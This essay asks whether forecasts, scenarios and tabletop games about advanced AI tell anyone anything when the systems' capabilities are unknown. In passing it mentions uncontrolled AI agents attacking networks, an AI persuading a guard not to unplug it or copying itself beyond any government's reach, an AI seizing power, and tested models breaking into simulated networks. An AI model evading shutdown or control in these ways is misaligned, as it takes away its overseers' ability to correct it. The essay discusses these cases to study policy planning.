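# Are Forecasts and Scenario Games About Advanced AI Useful When Its Capabilities Are Unknown?

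## What forecasts, scenarios and games claim, and what is unknown about advanced AI

Forecasts, scenarios and tabletop exercises are ways to think ahead about artificial intelligence (AI) systems that nobody has built yet. Think tanks produce them for governments, AI researchers argue over them, and current and former officials take part in the exercises. All three usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost all such tasks, though definitions of both terms vary.

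A capability is something a system can do at a stated level of reliability, cost and speed. Engineers can test the capabilities of an existing system, but whoever designs an exercise about a system that doesn't exist yet has to decide what it can do. A capability chosen this way is called an assumed capability. The choice affects the story, which will differ depending on whether the imagined system can break into any computer network on earth or only badly defended ones. The dispute is over how much anyone can learn from an exercise that starts from assumed capabilities.

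### The exercises

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how probable it is, that can later be scored against the outcome. "There is a 70 per cent chance that an AI model will pass this test by the end of next year" is a forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and averages the result over many questions. Lower scores are better. The forecast above scores 0.09 if the model passes and 0.49 if it fails, while answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, gives a score of 0.207 for yes-or-no AI questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, which is modestly better than answering 50 per cent every time.

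A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, with or without a probability attached. Climate researchers have used scenarios for decades. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, describes a scenario as a plausible account based on a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces, and says that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

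For *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), staff at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, started with 25 features of the world that might matter and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team threw out the sets that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into roughly ten types. Among those dropped as irrelevant were futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team left these out because it thought misuse was more useful for policymakers to read about, not because it thought such futures were unlikely. That is a reasonable editorial choice, but it means the finished set can't be used to estimate probabilities.

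A tabletop exercise is a discussion game in which people play decision-makers facing a scenario; a wargame is the military form. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise run by the research organisation RAND, in which players advised the US President on a cyberattack that turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents.

### What their authors claim

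Authors can make different claims for the same kind of exercise. They may claim that something will happen, that something follows if a certain capability exists, or only that the players learned something.

A claim that something will happen is wrong if it doesn't happen. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, that one miss proves little, so judging the forecaster fairly takes a long run of forecasts. Vague claims such as "AGI may arrive in the coming decades" can't be tested even that way, because they will look right whatever happens.

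A conditional claim has the form "if the system can do X, then Y follows". Someone who makes such a claim is not predicting X. For example, someone might argue that if an AI agent can copy itself across the world's data centres, no single government can switch it off. This claim would be refuted if such an agent appeared and one government did switch it off. A critic could also refute it before any such agent exists by finding a gap in the argument. For instance, the agent might need rare hardware that only a few buildings have. If the agent never appears, the claim is not refuted, but the work was of little use.

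An example shows the difference between these two claims. Suppose the chance of X is 10 per cent and the chance of Y, given X, is 80 per cent. The chance of reaching Y through X is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. A reader who puts X at 1 per cent gets 0.8 per cent, even if they accept every step of the reasoning from X to Y. Arguments about AI scenarios often stall because the critic disputes the chance of X while the author defends the chance of Y given X.

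The most modest claim is that the players learned something. Smith and colleagues report, for instance, that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack, and so came to see identifying the attacker quickly as a priority. Later events cannot confirm or refute this kind of claim. It fails if the players already knew as much, if they forget it by the time it matters, or if what they learned is false. Testing it would require comparing people who played with similar people who did not.

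Readers sometimes treat scenarios as forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, for example, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) scores the well-known scenario AI 2027 against company data. Whether that is fair depends on what AI 2027 claimed, which is worth checking for any exercise before judging it.

### What is unknown

The phrase "unknown capabilities" covers at least five unknowns, and two people who disagree about an exercise may have different ones in mind.

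Nobody knows whether AI of the kind imagined in these forecasts, scenarios and games will exist. Part of the difficulty is that people define AGI differently. Smith and colleagues point out that some define it as AI that performs every intellectual task at human level or better, while others stress the ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. A machine could satisfy one definition and not the other, and people would then disagree about whether AGI had arrived even after the machine was built.

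The arrival date of AGI is also unknown. Convergence Analysis describes three scenarios by the economist Antonin Korinek that differ only in timing: business as usual, AGI in about twenty years, and AGI in about five. The date matters even to someone who is certain that AGI will come, because a ministry could train a generation of specialists in twenty years but would have to manage with roughly its current staff if it had only five.

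A system's capabilities are the unknown that gets most of the attention, and they are hard to measure even for systems that exist. The best-known measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human needs, that a model completes with 50 per cent probability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the figures for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the scale is uneven. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. So a model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

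Naam makes a different complaint, about what the tasks represent. He compares the time horizons that benchmark scores imply, at 80 per cent success, with what OpenAI and Google found when their models did the companies' own work. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Tidy test problems and messy office work require different capabilities, so a scenario author who writes "the AI can do month-long tasks" has to say which kind of task they mean.

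A system may also have an ability but little chance to use it. It may need more chips or electricity than anyone can supply, or its maker may block dangerous uses. Two scenarios with the same AI can therefore end differently. CFG's team listed chip supply and the stock of good training text among the drivers of AI progress, and one of their nine questions was about the strength of guardrails against misuse.

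The last unknown is what everyone else will be able to do by then. How dangerous an attacker is depends on the defenders, who will have AI too. Game designers often assume that the rest of the world stays the same. Smith and colleagues told their players to assume that technology and geopolitics had not changed much and that today's weak points remained. The assumption is defensible because they set the game only 12 to 18 months ahead, and it keeps a two-hour game playable. But it also means that the imagined AI faces a world that has not prepared for it. In a game set ten years ahead, the same assumption would heavily bias the outcome towards disaster.

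If each of these five unknowns had only three possible answers, there would be 243 possible futures to consider. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 parameters and 47 values in all, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian's team reduced these to four scenarios by surveying experts on each parameter and looking for clusters in the replies. As Convergence Analysis notes, the four scenarios can be no more accurate than the experts' judgments.

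### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for situations where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations where they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group.

A couple buying a house faces the risk, in Knight's sense, that it will burn down this year. Nobody can say whether this particular house will burn, but insurers have records of thousands like it and can put a price on the danger. The couple faces uncertainty about whether the town's one large employer will close within ten years, because they can name the outcomes but no table of similar towns and firms gives the odds. If they want a house that their grandchildren will be glad to inherit, they face deep uncertainty. They do not know what work people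 will do by then or what will make a town prosper, and they disagree about whether living near family matters more than money. The DMDU Society, an association of researchers who study decisions of this kind, uses the term where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to results, how probable the various conditions are, or which results matter and how much.

Forecasters call Knight's group of similar cases a reference class. The largest questions about AI have no obvious one, because AGI has never arrived before and there is no record of how often humanity comes through it safely. Convergence Analysis also describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, debated the chance that AI causes human extinction. After months of argument the two groups' estimates were still far apart, which is an example of experts who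 "cannot agree". Robert Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, treats such disagreement as a reason for caution about prediction itself, which in these conditions can often "undermine trust and hinder good decisions".

Knight was less strict than people who cite him against forecasting might suggest. He observed that a person facing a single unrepeatable choice still turns an opinion into odds and treats those odds like any others. He added that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by almost any common feature. Questions about AI also differ in how uncertain they are. Forecasters have a track record to draw on when judging whether the next model will beat the last one on an existing test, but they have none for whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

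### How things stand in late 2026

Some capabilities that authors had to assume a few years ago have now been documented. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly secured company network only in April 2026. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a far better secured network, with no deliberately planted way in, on every completed run. The newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending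 the network, so the result doesn't show how the models would do against an alert security team. Other capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this is true of the capabilities that matter for AI research. METR has separately estimated that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic, but the published study was heavily redacted, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Insiders also told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. Outsiders therefore have to guess at some capabilities that already exist and that a few hundred people may have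 seen.

### The dispute

Critics argue that an exercise about an AI system that doesn't exist yet can only reflect what its authors assumed the system could do. Forecasters respond that capabilities are partly predictable, because trends and test results narrow the range enough to make probabilities worth stating. Scenario planners and game designers say they don't need to predict capabilities, because people who have worked through a crisis in advance will handle a real one better.

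Four questions divide them:

1. How far do assumptions decide results? If a small change to the imagined AI reverses the ending, the critics are largely right about that exercise. If the ending survives large changes, they are not.
2. What do past technologies show? People wrote scenarios about other inventions before those inventions existed, and in many cases events have since shown which parts held up.
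3. Do exercises improve judgement? Players may come away wiser, or they may come away with a vivid memory of something that was never likely.
4. Can anyone plan without settling the capability? If some policies do acceptably well whether the AI turns out weak or strong, governments can act on those while the argument about capability goes on.

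## The objection that such exercises only return their assumptions

Laid out in steps, the critics' objection runs as follows:

1. The conclusion of an exercise depends on the assumed capability. Give the imagined system different powers and the story ends differently.
2. Nothing that anyone has observed tells the authors which powers to give it. Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist, and tests of today's systems do not show where progress will stop.
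3. The authors therefore chose the capability, and they could reasonably have chosen another.
4. So the conclusion tells the reader what the authors chose, and nothing about what will happen.

Suppose two teams each design a tabletop exercise for the same interior ministry. One team assumes that the AI can run on any ordinary computer it breaks into, and the other assumes that it needs a specialised data centre. Players in the first exercise conclude that the ministry must be able to cut off whole networks within an hour, while those in the second conclude that it mainly needs a register of data centres and someone with the authority to switch them off. Both teams worked carefully and their players reasoned well, but the ministry now has two different plans and no measurement it can use to decide which to fund. Better players or a longer game wouldn't help, because the difference comes from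 what each team assumed about the AI before the game began.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims, and either can be false of a particular exercise. The ending may stay the same when the assumed capability changes, or trends and tests may rule out most of the alternatives. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a proposal for assessing the risks of the most capable AI models, accepts a very strong version of step 2, that nobody can list all the events that matter, let alone estimate their probabilities. It still recommends inventing catastrophes systematically and then analysing them. This is consistent only if the invented catastrophes have some use other than prediction.

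### Technology whose limits nobody knows

In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, argues for step 2 by imagining a time traveller who gives Isaac Newton an iPhone. The traveller uses it to show Newton films, music and his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton explained optics and invented calculus, but he lived long before there was a science of electricity. He would not know that the phone needs charging, so he might suppose that it would glow forever, as a prism works forever. Having seen it make light without fire, he might also wonder whether it could turn lead into gold.

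Brooks thinks everyone is in Newton's position when a technology is far enough from what they understand. They don't know its limits, so they can claim it will do anything, and no observation can count against the claim. He often met this reasoning in arguments about AGI, where people told him that he did not understand how powerful it would be. He replied that this "is not an argument".

A sceptic might say that someone could unplug an AI confined to one building. The other side answers that a clever enough AI would talk the guard out of it. The sceptic then proposes a building without guards, and the other side makes the AI clever enough to deal with that too. Someone who keeps adding abilities to the AI can't lose the argument, but they are no longer describing any particular machine.

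In the story, Newton only overestimates the phone, but someone who knows nothing about radio could just as easily underestimate it by denying that it would carry his voice to another country. When a machine's limits are unknown, there is reason to distrust any confident claim about its powers, including claims that it can do little.

Someone could resist step 2 by saying that trends show where a technology is going. Brooks gives a counterexample from his own fundraising. The storage on a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and he used to ask sponsors what people would do with all that memory if the growth continued. Doubling every year for ten more years would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256. The growth stopped once the device could hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos, because buyers had little reason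 to pay for more. This example shows that a trend can stop abruptly, but not how often that happens.

Brooks also criticizes "Hollywood scenarios", in which the world is unchanged except for one new invention. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. Brooks argues that AI pessimists make the same mistake when they imagine a hostile superintelligence appearing in today's world. He expects weaker machines to come first, some of them merely annoying, and people to have changed their world by the time anything dangerous arrives. A scenario author can meet this criticism by describing what else has changed by the year of the story, or by setting the story close to the present, as RAND's designers did.

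Brooks goes further, however, and states flatly that the challenges "will not be sudden and unexpected". That is a forecast about how a technology will develop, yet in the same essay Brooks calls the properties of AGI "completely unknown". Nobody can know that AGI will arrive by small steps if its limits are unknown.

Several of Brooks's statements about what AI could not do are now out of date. In 2017 he wrote that programs able to label a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park had "no chance" of saying what shape a Frisbee is or whether a person can eat one. Today's leading chatbots can label such a photo and answer both questions. He also wrote that machine learning needed specially prepared data and a custom structure for each new kind of problem, and that AGI research was mostly stuck on reasoning and common sense, as AI had been for fifty years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's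 *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that people still commonly described AI as narrow and brittle in mid-2022, and writes that less than three years later general-purpose models could produce almost any content that a talented human could. Brooks had also called the success of deep learning, the method behind these systems, "an isolated event". He allowed that others might follow, but a reader who concluded that progress was about to level off would have been badly wrong.

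None of this justifies a claim that no observation could count against. If someone says in 2026 that the next AI will get round any obstacle, Brooks's complaint applies just as it did in 2017. But people can now find out more. Newton could have learned about the battery by leaving the phone on overnight, and testers now do something similar with AI models, as AISI did when it tested them on simulated company networks.

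How much such tests help with systems not yet built depends on how closely those systems resemble the old ones. Lazar expects AI that transforms society to be at least as similar in design to today's models as R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. He finds this encouraging, but GPT-2 struggled to stay coherent for a page, and someone who knew its design thoroughly would not have known from the design what R1 could do.

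### The "if" that becomes a "then"

A decade before Brooks, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised writers on the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He thought they were debating immortality and mind-reading machines as though these were on their way. He describes a kind of sentence that first suggests a technology might be possible, then draws a consequence that needs attention now. By the end, the reader has stopped thinking of the technology as a mere possibility. One of his examples concerns AI: if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, we need to adjust the criminal code so that it holds machines responsible. Someone who starts drafting the new code has skipped the question of whether machines will have that kind of agency.

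Nordmann's harshest example is about research on ageing. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure was tantamount to murder, but he rejects the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. A philosopher who replied to him in the same journal in 2008 pointed out that he attributes this second claim to nobody. The closest he comes is a remark by the campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who sees no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. Nordmann has better evidence elsewhere, where he quotes James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos, who was not an uncritical enthusiast. Wilsdon describes enhancement technologies that "start moving from the pages of science fiction into the laboratory" and eventually reach the market, although nobody had shown that they would do either.

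The slide can begin with the word "possible". Something is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. Nordmann thinks promoters of nanotechnology kept confusing the two, and people who write AI scenarios can do the same. No law of physics forbids a computer that outwits every security team on earth, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to make one.

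To support the distinction he cites the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who contrasts devices that people could physically construct with objects that exist only in mathematics. Urquhart's example of the second kind is a machine that succeeds at Turing's imitation game by passing for a human in written conversation, because of the amount of computation it might need. This looked like a safe example in 2007, but engineers have since built machines that converse fluently, and millions of people use them. The distinction is still sound, but it is much harder to apply than it looks, because nobody can write down the limits of engineering the way physicists can write down the laws of nature.

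Nordmann also accuses futurists of reversing the burden of proof, and here too his example is AI. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was "at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite. He concluded that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption, and that it was important to consider the possibility that someone would build intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann objects that people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that it is real, while Bostrom, he thinks, asks for a future to be taken seriously merely because nobody can be sure it is impossible. He compares this to creationists who demand equal standing for their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

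He is right that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to prepare for it, since nobody can rule out more than a tiny share of imaginable technologies. But he reads too much into the passage when he calls it an inference from lack of certainty to equal probability. Bostrom doesn't say the two possibilities are equally likely, and only asks people to consider one of them. Given what AI can now do, that was good advice, but one good result doesn't validate the method. The same reasoning would have justified attention to a great many inventions that went nowhere.

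The philosopher who replied in 2008 argues that, on ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, it can be worth preparing for a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough. If an accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cost £10 billion, the expected loss is £100 million, so a precaution that halves the chance is worth up to £50 million. This answers the objection that an event is too improbable to bother with. It is a weaker reply to step 2, because the calculation requires a probability, and the critics complain that nobody knows it.

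The reasoning also goes wrong when people don't multiply the harm by its probability. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, give the example of the "one percent doctrine", the view that officials must treat a threat as a certainty if there is a 1 per cent chance that it is real. They blame the doctrine for the American fixation on Iraq's weapons programmes. An official who applied it to the accident above would make the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann describes, and would be willing to spend a hundred times too much.

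### Attention, and questions that may make no sense

Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource. He says that while ethicists were discussing thought-controlled machines, surgeons were already implanting electrodes in the brain that relieve tremors or depression when switched on, and few ethicists had looked at how these affect a person's independence. The 2008 reply argues that whether a subject is speculative is beside the point, because ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, even if it is not current or most likely. It adds that a ban on speculative subjects would leave science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. Lazar, writing about AI, adds that whether work on one problem draws attention away from another is an empirical question that nobody can settle by reasoning alone.

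The limited evidence is mixed. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, look at the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 the geneticist Francis Collins imagined that by 2010 doctors would be prescribing preventive drugs based on a patient's genes. That had not happened on anything like the scale he described, but the early ethical work still helped lawmakers and professional bodies write rules. On stem cells, King and colleagues find that argument about the moral status of embryos drew attention away from other issues, such as informed consent and the exploitation of women. But laboratories were already destroying embryos, so that argument was not speculative and a ban on speculation would not have helped.

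Nordmann's most radical charge is that questions about transformed human beings are unintelligible. He argues that people cannot imagine themselves as something other than they are, so they cannot judge whether a different humanity would be better. He asks whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start beating each other up. The philosopher who answered him in 2008 says this problem arguably doesn't exist, but that she has no space to explain why.

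The charge does not apply to most AI exercises. It is clear what it means to ask whether a model could break into a power company's network, or what a president should do about it. The charge applies more to scenarios set long after superintelligence arrives, when the people living with the outcome may no longer want what people want now. Lazar compares forecasting a world of unconstrained scientific progress to predicting what would happen if a genie granted infinite wishes.

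Nordmann thinks imaginary technology can still be worth discussing. Philosophers may use far-fetched cases, as Descartes used his deceiving demon, provided they don't believe in them. He also recommends examining the visions that scientists and funders promote, to see how credible they are and whether they would solve a problem that anyone has. He says one sign that a future is worth discussing is that it is used to justify research somebody is funding now. AGI meets that test because some AI companies say they are trying to build it or something beyond it. Lazar suggests starting this way, by asking a company that promises a safe superintelligence how it would keep that system under democratic control.

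### Checking expectations instead of banning them

Nordmann and Arie Rip later proposed that ethicists do "reality checks" on technological promises before debating them, by tracing who made the promise and whether that person is accountable for it. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agree with the aim but think the proposal covers too little. Someone promoting a new device claims that it will work, that people will use it as intended and that the result will be good, and each claim needs its own check.

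Their example is a chip that would let men test their fertility at home by counting sperm as they pass an electrode. They recommend visiting the laboratory to find out whether the chip will work, because researchers are franker about problems there than in press releases. In this case the researchers did not think the chip was accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests. To find out whether people will use it as intended, one can ask gynaecologists and patients how a man would get the chip, how often he would have to repeat the test and who would tell him the result.

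Judging whether the result will be good takes more imagination, because promoters tend to exaggerate what a technology will do while assuming that everyone's values will stay the same. Technology can change those values. Lucivero and colleagues note that the contraceptive pill weakened the link between sex and procreation on which much of the condemnation of homosexuality had rested.

People who write AI exercises could already use the second check. Someone whose imaginary AI replaces half the staff of a tax office could ask tax officials which decisions the law requires a person to sign, and would probably change the story as a result. The first check is harder to use. The fertility researchers had a device in their laboratory, but nobody can inspect an AI system that hasn't been built, and outsiders can't simply visit the companies that hold the strongest unreleased models. Lucivero and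 colleagues also treat a claim as plausible if it convinces a particular audience. They therefore want to widen the audience, but a wide audience can still be convinced of something false.

Racine, Martin and Chandler, in *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics*, make more modest demands. They first ask authors to state their assumptions and check them against research from several disciplines. A reader who disagrees with an assumed capability can then see what to change, although the capability is no more likely than before. The philosopher Armin Grunwald also accepts speculation if its authors are clear about how much anyone knows, although he would call the result exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

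Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, also tries to narrow the objection. He distinguishes attempts to predict the future from work that plans towards a goal, explores several possibilities or examines the assumptions in people's visions of the future. He argues that Nordmann has only prediction in mind. But the other kinds of work can have similar problems. Although an exploratory scenario is not a prediction, readers can still treat it as one, and a ministry that has seen four scenarios may well plan only for those four.

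### A minimal rewrite of the future

Montgomery and Nelson, who study security policy, want to constrain scenarios with a rule borrowed from counterfactual history. A historian who asks how the First World War might have been avoided should change as little as possible. The historian may suppose that the Archduke's driver took a different turn in Sarajevo, but not that Austria had jet aircraft. Montgomery and Nelson likewise ask scenario authors for a "minimal rewrite of the future", without heroic assumptions about technology or major breaks in its course.

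They list AI predictions that would violate the rule. Some would violate Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Others require a sudden leap in the size of quantum computers, or assume that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", when technological change escapes human control. The last group depends on machine learning methods or datasets that don't exist or that nobody could gather. A companion rule limits the people in the story to what present governments and armies could do. An enemy cannot adopt AI instantly and perfectly, and the American military still has to test and buy whatever it uses. The scenario must also be creative enough to give the reader a new idea.

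The rule dates from November 2020, so we can compare what it would have excluded with what has happened since. It would have excluded an early singularity, which has not occurred. But its ban on methods that don't exist would also have excluded today's "reasoning models". Lazar explains that language models used to have two built-in weaknesses. They spent the same amount of computation on every word or fragment of a word, however much depended on it, and they tended to continue a line of reasoning even when it led nowhere. Developers then used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to teach models to spend more computation on hard problems, and the resulting models can go back and choose differently. No such method was in use in 2020, so a story written then about an AI that works at a hard problem, notices its mistake and starts again would have broken the rule. An editor applying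 the rule would probably also have struck out a program that breaks unaided into a well-secured company network, something AISI reported in 2026.

A defender of the rule could reply that it forbids breaks in a trend but allows its continuation. Language models were already improving in 2020 as their makers enlarged them, so an author who followed that trend could have predicted capable chatbots without assuming a break. But whether a scenario obeys the rule then depends on which trend its author follows. A historian can compare a rewrite with what happened, while a scenario's author can compare the scenario only with their own forecast. Even the sceptics disagree about which forecast is modest. Montgomery and Nelson think a sober author would assume that Moore's law holds, but Brooks had written three years earlier that it was coming to an end.

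Montgomery and Nelson recognize part of the problem. They warn that planners who reason from familiar cases may focus on existing machine learning systems and disregard newer and more disruptive ones, but a planner who applied their rule strictly would do just that. They also dismiss the well-known story of an AI that exterminates humanity to make paperclips, because they think it crowds out more likely dangers. Their example of a more likely danger is an AI that deliberately seizes power, which many readers in 2020 would also have called a heroic assumption.

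The rule makes sense for an exercise set a year or so ahead, when most of the technology will be a version of what people already have. Over six years it would have excluded some of the developments that mattered most. An organisation that commissions several scenarios could apply the rule to most and waive it for one or two.

Lazar proposes a looser limit, which he calls the "technological horizon". It includes the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and society. Within it, he asks what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems gained some further capability. He holds society roughly constant because varying it too would leave far too much to guess. This comes close to the Hollywood scenario that Brooks complained about, and Lazar concedes that if an AI is going to affect every part of society,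 holding everything else constant is the riskier choice.

### Conditional claims

The interior ministry's two teams cannot show that the ministry will ever face the AI they imagined. But if the AI does need a specialised data centre, a register of data centres will help to find it, whichever team guessed right about the AI. Similarly, an engineer who calculates that a bridge will collapse in a magnitude 8 earthquake has chosen the magnitude, but the collapse follows from the bridge's design and the strength of its steel. Step 4 of the objection is therefore correct about an unconditional conclusion, such as "AI agents will overrun our networks", when the only support for it is an exercise that assumed agents able to do so. It is wrong about the conditional claim "if X, then Y", because the people who design an exercise can choose X freely and still be mistaken about whether Y follows.

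A conditional claim that puts no limits on the AI's capability is true but useless, because an AI that can do anything can defeat any government. Brooks's complaint applies in full to such claims, and the remedy is to state what the system can't do, how often it fails and what it costs to run. The predicted consequence also needs evidence. Engineers have tested a great deal of steel, but the author of a scenario may have only a hunch about how a cabinet would behave in the third week of a crisis. A long scenario may contain dozens of such hunches, and the reader has to accept all of them to accept the ending.

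Lazar is too hopeful in thinking that conditional projections cannot plausibly add to the hype about AI, since the writers Nordmann quotes so easily lost sight of their own conditions. The risk is greatest when an exercise ends in advice. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre discusses the "God Machine", an imaginary device that stops people from carrying out seriously immoral acts. The philosophers who invented it use it to think about freedom, and nobody mistakes it for a proposal. According to the post, it is less clear in debates about drugs that improve thinking whether a writer is clarifying an idea or telling schools and medical councils what to do. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, likewise finds unrealistic cases harder to justify in applied ethics than in basic moral philosophy, where a writer may want to test whether a principle holds in extreme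 conditions.

A report that tells the ministry to build its register now goes beyond a conditional claim, and the register costs money whether or not the AI arrives. To defend the instruction, the report must give a reason to think the capability is likely enough to justify the cost, or show that the register would be worth having anyway.

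## The case for forecasting capabilities anyway

A recommendation that a ministry build a register of data centres should rest on some idea of how likely the AI is to arrive. Forecasters think they can estimate this, and that the ministry needs the estimate. Suppose the register costs £5 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage if the AI came. On money alone, it is worth building if the chance is above 0.5 per cent. A minister who decides whether to fund it is therefore betting on whether the chance is above or below that figure, even without having thought of a number.

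Forecasters also think the critics exaggerate how little anyone knows. Even though nobody can say what a superintelligence could do, people can make a reasonable guess about the next model from how fast the last five improved. Unlike a vague warning, a numerical guess can be tested against what happens.

### The case against a number for extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attack the most ambitious use of this method, putting a probability on AI causing human extinction. They imagine announcing an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take that figure seriously without seeing the evidence, but they think people in the policy debate accept AI extinction figures that are no better supported.

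A forecaster could try to support such a figure with a reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these tells anyone whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is far more unusual than a Greek exit.

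A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power that AGI would need, which usually assumes that AGI needs about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and the estimate doesn't show whether anyone would lose control of AGI.

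Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has only judgement and perhaps a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the record helps. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would change their minds about aliens. They also argue that if a democratic government restricts the release of AI models, it owes an explanation to the people who are worse off because they can't use them, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one.

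The comparison with aliens is a good objection to a probability given without support, but it fits only half of the problem. Unlike aliens, AGI is something several companies are trying to build, and they publish test results every few months. So there is evidence about whether a very capable system will arrive, though far less about whether it would kill everyone. The lack of a reference class also doesn't justify ignoring the risk. A reader who commented on AI as Normal Technology asked what people should do if they received reliable but vague news that aliens would arrive in twenty years. Governments would be foolish to ignore that news, even with no past cases or theory to guide them.

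### A reply from a forecaster

In a reply to the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, a product manager at Metaculus argues that everyone makes claims about the future, including people who refuse to use numbers. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. Words such as "unlikely" also mean different things to different people, so two officials can agree that an outcome is unlikely and still disagree about its probability.

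Using numbers doesn't entirely solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. This baffled the experts, but they could at least see that they disagreed with her.

An example in the Metaculus reply shows how putting numbers on beliefs makes disagreements and mistakes easier to find. One person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and another puts it at 10 per cent. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80 per cent chance and would raise the risk only to 10.2 per cent. These figures show where the two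 people disagree, but they also contain a mistake. A 1 per cent chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction, already implies a total risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the first person's original estimate. Readers could not have caught this error if that person had said only "negligible" and "a bit worrying".

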